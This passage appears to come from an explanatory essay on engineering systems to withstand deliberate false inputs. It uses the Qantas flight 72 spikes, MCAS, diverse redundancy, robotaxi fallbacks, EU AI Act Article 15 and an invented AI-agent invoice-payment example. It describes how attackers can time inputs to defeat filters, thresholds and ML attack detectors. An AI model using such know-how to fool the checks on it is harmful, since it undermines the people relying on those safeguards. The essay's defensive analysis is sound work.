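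(2.3 + 50.6) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

The computers concluded that the aircraft was about to stall.

Two other precautions did not help. The computers were designed to switch off one of the two protections that pushed the nose down if the angle they were using exceeded 30 degrees. The spike was well above that, but the computers averaged it with the correct reading and got 26 degrees. After the spike, they also limited how quickly the angle they were using could change, so it returned to normal gradually. In the simulation, the false value needed to last only about 0.4 seconds after the wait ended to produce a nose-down command lasting about 1.8 seconds.

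The filter worked very well against ordinary faults. In more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, this was the only known flight on which the weakness caused a dive. Even on that flight, the spikes continued until landing but caused only two dives. Chance rarely produces the necessary spacing, but a person who knows the filter's timing can work out which pattern will pass, so the safety record is little guide to the risk of a deliberate attack. Adversaries look for such patterns because they make a rare accident repeatable, which is also why the attackers in the water treatment experiment stayed just below the alarm threshold.

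Nothing suggests that anyone caused the spikes deliberately. An attacker would have needed to control data inside the aircraft, which is much harder than sending a false radio signal. The investigators never found the exact cause, though they could not rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip. Airbus has since redesigned the filter. Filters in more accessible systems need tests against inputs designed to defeat them, as well as recordings of past faults.

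### Softer thresholds and short delays

A system that switches on and off at the same level can react repeatedly to tiny changes. If an alarm starts and stops at 12 degrees, a reading that moves between 11.9 and 12.1 will trigger it again and again. If it resets only below 8, the same reading triggers it once. The new MCAS also uses separate levels. With separate levels, however, the alarm lasts longer after a real danger has passed, and an attacker who briefly produces a reading of 12 can then keep it on with a reading of only 9.

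A graded response increases with the strength of the evidence instead of jumping from no action to full action. For example, a website can slow a suspicious visitor slightly at first and block them only if the evidence becomes stronger. A small false input then usually has only a small effect. But the response to a real attack also starts weakly, and an attacker can cause some harm with inputs too weak to trigger a system with a single sharp threshold.

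A short delay filters out brief errors. If 90% of a gas detector's false alarms last less than ten seconds, waiting ten seconds before closing the valve prevents 90% of the needless shutdowns, but it also lets every real leak continue for ten seconds longer. A delay doesn't protect against an attacker who can sustain a false signal, unless someone uses the time to check whether the signal is real.

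The A330's protection against stalling acted immediately above 500 feet, but below that height, where a false dive would be most dangerous, it acted only if the angle of attack remained too high for at least two seconds. Spikes like those on Qantas flight 72 could not trigger it there, because the computers would reject a unit whose readings were wrong for more than one second. The delay also slowed the response to a real stall near the ground. Airbus simulated false dives just above 500 feet, where the delay did not apply, and found that the aircraft would lose less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

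### Varied designs and looser coupling

Several copies of the same check provide little protection against a flaw they share. Different designs may fail on different inputs, but engineers can't assume they will. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In two 2026 preprints, researchers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial overlap in the failures.

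Ghanem proposes measuring the problem with a ratio:

*ρ* = observed rate of joint failure / rate expected if failures were independent

A *ρ* of 1 means that the designs fail independently, and a higher value means that they tend to fail together. Suppose that one model misjudges 4% of test cases and another misjudges 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.2% of cases. If both are wrong in 1% instead, *ρ* is 5, and the second model adds much less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

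Anderson and Shumailov describe a way to make copies of one model differ. Developers choose a set of internal values for each copy and train the copy to avoid them. If one of those values appears later, the input is probably unlike the copy's training data, and the copy can raise an alarm. Each copy has a different set, so an attacker who finds an input that one copy fails to detect cannot rely on it working against the others.

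Varied designs cost more to build, test and repair. They also give conflicting results more often, and if any one of them can trigger an action, an attacker only needs to fool the weakest one.

Looser coupling limits the damage when several parts fail together. If the data centres in Virginia had used different settings for counting voltage dips, fewer might have disconnected at once. Operators can also reconnect equipment in stages, or require a pause before one system acts on another's output. These changes can make normal operation slower and less efficient. If a network isolates any section that looks infected, an attacker may also be able to cut off a healthy section by faking signs of infection.

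### Disagreement as a way to stop a system

Suppose that a system has two sensors and that an attacker controls one of them. No simple rule for combining the readings removes the attacker's influence:

| Rule | What the attacker can cause |
|---|---|
| Act if either sensor reports danger | A false action |
| Act only if both report danger | A missed danger |
| Shut down if the sensors disagree | A shutdown |

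A third sensor and a majority vote would defeat this attacker, but not one who controls two sensors. On the A330, if two units gave similar wrong angles, the computers would reject the correct one. Airbus knew this when it designed the aircraft, but judged it extremely improbable that two units would fail at once. That judgement covers accidents, and designers would need to reassess it for any system where one person could interfere with two sensors.

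If a system stops whenever its inputs disagree, anyone who can make them disagree can stop it. An accident can also stop it. On the 737 MAX, a large enough disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors switches MCAS off until the end of the flight, and the FAA mentions a bird strike as something that could bend one of these sensors. Requiring agreement lowers the risk of a false action but raises the risk of losing the function. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens after the system stops.

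### Choosing the safe state

Losing MCAS for the rest of a flight is much less dangerous than letting it act on a false reading. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that pilots do not need MCAS to fly the aircraft. Tests by Boeing and the FAA confirmed that the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall is acceptable without it. Boeing couldn't simply remove MCAS because, without it, the control column feels lighter than the rules require in a few unusual manoeuvres.

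Stopping may be safe or dangerous for a driverless car in traffic. Some countries require a simple backup program that slows a confused car and stops it without changing lanes. This usually makes sense when one car has a fault. But Anderson and Shumailov warn that an adversary who confused many cars at once, by jamming or spoofing their satellite signals, could block a country's streets with stationary robotaxis and leave ambulances stuck behind them.

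A useful test is to ask what would happen if an attacker could put every copy of the system into its safe state at any time, for as long as they liked. With MCAS, thousands of pilots would fly aircraft with a slightly lighter control column, but with robotaxis, whole cities could stop moving. Robotaxis therefore need a less drastic fallback, such as continuing slowly to the side of the road using the sensors that still agree, and only a person or a separate system should be able to stop the whole fleet.

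Some systems cannot switch off, such as the A330's flight computers, which move the aircraft's control surfaces and so fall back to simpler modes instead. During the second dive on Qantas flight 72, the computers changed to a mode without one of the two protections that had pushed the nose down. The remaining protection could then move the elevators, which raise or lower the nose, by only 6 degrees, compared with 10 during the first dive.

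Anderson and Shumailov argue that detecting an attack on a machine-learning model is much easier than building a model that resists every attack. They therefore recommend switching the larger system to a more cautious mode when there are signs of attack. This is sensible if the cautious mode passes the test above. Otherwise, better detection gives the attacker a more reliable way to cause the harm.

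### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in recruitment and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. It lists redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Systems that continue to learn after release must be designed to reduce the risk that their biased outputs affect their later inputs. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, protective measures must cover inputs designed to make a model err.

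Article 15 does not limit how large an action can be, how many times it can be repeated or how long a correction can take. It leaves developers to choose measures that suit the risk, which is understandable for a law that covers so many kinds of system. But a company could concentrate on making its model more accurate and give too little attention to the harm it can do when it is wrong.

The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act itself lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have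 their own safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Machinery will mostly follow separate rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

### A worked choice: paying suppliers

For example, an AI agent might pay a company's suppliers and receive 100 requests a month to pay an invoice into a new bank account. In the past, one in 200 of these requests has been fraudulent. Staff can check a request by calling the number already on file. Each call costs $30, including staff time and the cost of paying late. If the agent pays a fraudulent request, the company loses the whole amount. All these numbers are invented, and a call is assumed to always reveal fraud.

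If the past rate continues, the agent should pay without a call only when the expected loss is less than the cost of delay:

amount / 200 < $30, so amount < $6,000

Suppose 80 of the requests are below this limit and average $1,000. Calling about the other 20 costs $600 a month, and fraud among the smaller payments costs an average of 80 × $1,000 / 200 = $400. The total is $1,000, compared with $3,000 for checking every request, so the limit seems to save $2,000 a month.

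If a criminal learns about the limit and sends 20 false invoices for $5,900 each, the agent pays them all and the company loses $118,000, almost five years of savings. The past fraud rate is a poor guide here because the criminal can choose both the number and the size of the requests.

The company could add a budget of $10,000 a month for unchecked payments to new accounts. This would cover about ten ordinary requests, and staff would have to check the other 90. Compared with checking everything, the company would save $300 in calls but lose an average of $50 to ordinary fraud, a net saving of $250. It would also risk losing up to $10,000 in an attack. The budget is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack in any month is below

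$250 / $10,000 = 2.5%

or about one attack every 40 months. A company that expects attacks more often should check every request.

Checking every request lets an attacker cause delays by flooding staff with forged ones. If staff can make 20 calls a day, checking 1,000 forged requests will take 50 working days. If the agent stops paying a supplier until staff have checked the request, the attacker can hold up payments to hundreds of real suppliers without stealing anything.

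A better safe state is to keep paying the account already on file. If the request is false, the supplier receives the money as usual. If it is true and the old account has closed, the bank will normally return the payment, and the supplier will have to wait. The forged requests can then delay only suppliers who really have changed accounts. If a supplier reports that a thief controls the old account, the agent should instead hold the payment, and staff should call that supplier first.
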